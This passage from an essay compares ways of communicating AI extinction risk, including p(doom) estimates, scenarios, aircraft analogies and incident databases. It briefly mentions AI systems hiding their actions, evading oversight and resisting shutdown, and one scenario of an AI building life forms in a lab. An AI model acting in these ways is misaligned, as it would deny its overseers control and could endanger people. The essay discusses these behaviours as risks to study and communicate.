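Some communicators describe possible outcomes or gaps in the evidence instead of giving a single estimate. Harford argues for scenarios with a story from the planner Kees van der Heijden. A large maker of mainframe computers had carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but had not thought seriously about what kind of machine would supply it. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped the company foresee laptops and game consoles. Similarly, a government can't work out from a p(doom) of 10% whether to protect power grids, watch biology laboratories or inspect AI companies.

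Scribner reports the finding of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence led by Yoshua Bengio, that current systems are not capable of causing humanity to lose control. Scribner then describes the gaps in their abilities, listing what AI would have to become much better at first, including long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting attempts to shut it down. This gives readers something to watch for, and people can agree on the list even if they disagree about how close the danger is.

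But such findings go out of date quickly, and people may hear "not yet" as "no", like the Rethink Priorities respondents who saw no need to worry about AI yet. Scenarios can instead lead people to overestimate a risk, since support theory predicts that describing a disaster in detail makes it seem more likely.

A Bloomberg article, published in Greek by Insider.gr as *Bloomberg: Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, asks whether AI will kill us all and says the best answer is that nobody knows. Its second-best answer is that AI probably won't, although the odds are still "worryingly high". The article is honest about the ignorance and still tells readers what the writer thinks, but "worryingly high" is as vague as Cowen's "distant possibility".

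### A confident prediction without a path

Yudkowsky and Soares state their conclusion in the title of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Soares told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that he considers everyone's death the most likely outcome and means this literally. He does not claim to know how it would happen, but one possibility he mentions is an AI that makes its own life forms in an automated laboratory.

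People can predict an outcome without predicting the path to it. A beginner who plays a chess champion can't predict the champion's moves but can be almost certain of losing. One commenter on Ngo's post goes further. He finds it hard to predict something as basic as when an AI system will become aware of its own situation. This makes him more pessimistic, because controlling AI requires knowledge, and people who can't foresee such basic things will probably struggle to make the system safe.

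The chess prediction, however, relies on knowing a good deal: that the champion is far stronger than the beginner, wants to win and has legal moves available. The same argument about AI assumes that the system is much more capable than people, that its goals conflict with theirs and that it can act on those goals in the physical world. Eric Xing, a computer scientist and biologist at Carnegie Mellon University, disputes the last assumption in the Scripps article. He compares making a virus to building a Lego model without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole thing. If he is right, making a virus is harder than it sounds, though an AI could have other ways to cause harm.

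Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objects that a scientific claim must be possible to disprove. Nobody can safely test the whole claim in the book's title, because that would require building the machine. Researchers can test parts of it, such as whether more capable systems resist being switched off more often. Communicators would answer Khlaaf better by naming those parts than by repeating the title.

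People also easily overlook the word "if" in the title. Shendruk gives Yudkowsky's p(doom) as over 95%. Someone who thought superintelligence would be 95% likely to kill everyone if built, but saw only a 50% chance of anyone building it this century, would have an overall estimate of about 48%. That person could agree with the title and still be hopeful about a ban.

The bluntness has won at least some attention. TheZvi says in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that the book persuaded Greg Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, to take existential risk seriously. One politician's response is weak evidence of how most readers react, and nobody counts the readers who put the book down because of its title.

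### The aircraft that may crash

Comparisons with vehicles turn an abstract probability into a familiar decision. The usual version asks whether people would board an aircraft if its engineers said it had a 10% chance of crashing. In September 2026, the introduction to Winnerman's *Welcome to the P(Doom) Economy*, an online newsletter, argued that nobody would allow a car on the road at the odds AI developers give. The comparison conveys how large a 10% risk is, which could help a listener who, like Khan, is inclined to treat 15% as good news.

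Shendruk points out that people can calculate the odds of dying in a plane crash from more than a century of safety records, while no such records exist for human extinction caused by AI. Comparing the two risks therefore presents a guess about AI as if it were a measurement.

Removing the number meets her objection. Suppose the engineers say that nobody has flown this kind of aircraft before, that they disagree about whether it will crash, and that none of them can calculate the odds. Most people would presumably still refuse to board. But, as with Alexander's starship, they would refuse partly because of something they know, in this case that an aircraft falls if an important part fails. Speakers have to argue separately that AI fails in a similar way.

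Passengers can also stay at home, but if Cowen is right, the world has no such option. Passengers who board have agreed to the risk, but the philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who carry most of the risk from AI are not the ones making the decisions. She compared the situation to that of bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. On her account, a closer analogy would be an experimental aircraft that someone else is flying over a city.

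### Harms that have already happened

Shendruk would prefer people to stop discussing p(doom), which she calls a hunch with a percent sign. She directs her readers instead to the AI Incident Database, which has collected more than 1,600 reports of harm or near harm. In one, fraudsters used fake videos of Canada's prime minister to take almost $1 million from an 86-year-old woman. Such incidents have already happened, so nobody has to estimate whether they are possible. Shendruk also thinks talk of extinction draws attention away from these incidents and from the companies that profit.

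A catalogue of past incidents can't include anything unprecedented, so a reader who relied on it would have the same trouble as the people Kates studied on flood plains. Shendruk acknowledges that it is also a rough measure of trends, because it depends on incidents that are public and that someone submits. A rise in reports could come partly from greater interest in AI. Her worry about distraction may apply to journalists and regulators, but Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of distraction in public opinion.

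Narayanan and Kapoor also point to existing problems, though they accept that people who warn of extinction are mostly sincere. In *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), they describe AI as amplifying dangers society already neglects, such as pandemics and cyberattacks. People who disagree about superintelligence could then support the same protections.

An example from Narayanan and Kapoor suggests that solid evidence is not enough to make governments act. In 2019, before Covid-19, a report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. It put the cost of adequate preparation in most countries at one or two dollars per person per year. Governments had estimates far better than any p(doom), and still did not prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is because voters reward spending on relief more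 than spending on prevention. If so, communicators who warn of more familiar dangers instead of extinction will have the evidence they need but will still struggle to motivate governments to prepare.

### Tests on laypeople

Researchers have tested some of these approaches on the public, but seldom with an AI catastrophe as the subject.

| Approach | Closest test among the studies discussed so far | Main limit |
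|---|---|---|
| Single probability | AI Impacts' argument from expert opinion, which was the least effective of its ten | Only about 45 readers |
| Range | Experiments on sea levels, unemployment and Covid-19 | No p(doom) |
| Belief and plausibility | None, and Lohn reports none | |
| Admitted gaps in evidence | Experiments on official figures and health advice | Not about AI |
| Scenarios | None that compared them with a probability | |
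| Confident prediction | Soares's talk at Harvard | No control group, and a self-selected audience |
| Aircraft analogy | None | |
| Concrete harms | The Seismic Foundation's message survey, and Hoes and Gilardi's headlines | Neither compared them with a p(doom) |

These studies can't show which approach is best, because some measured belief, some trust and some willingness to act. None tested whether listeners understood how uncertain the speaker was. A researcher could test this by asking people who had just heard "10%" whether the speaker had calculated or guessed the figure, what event it referred to, and by what date that event might happen.
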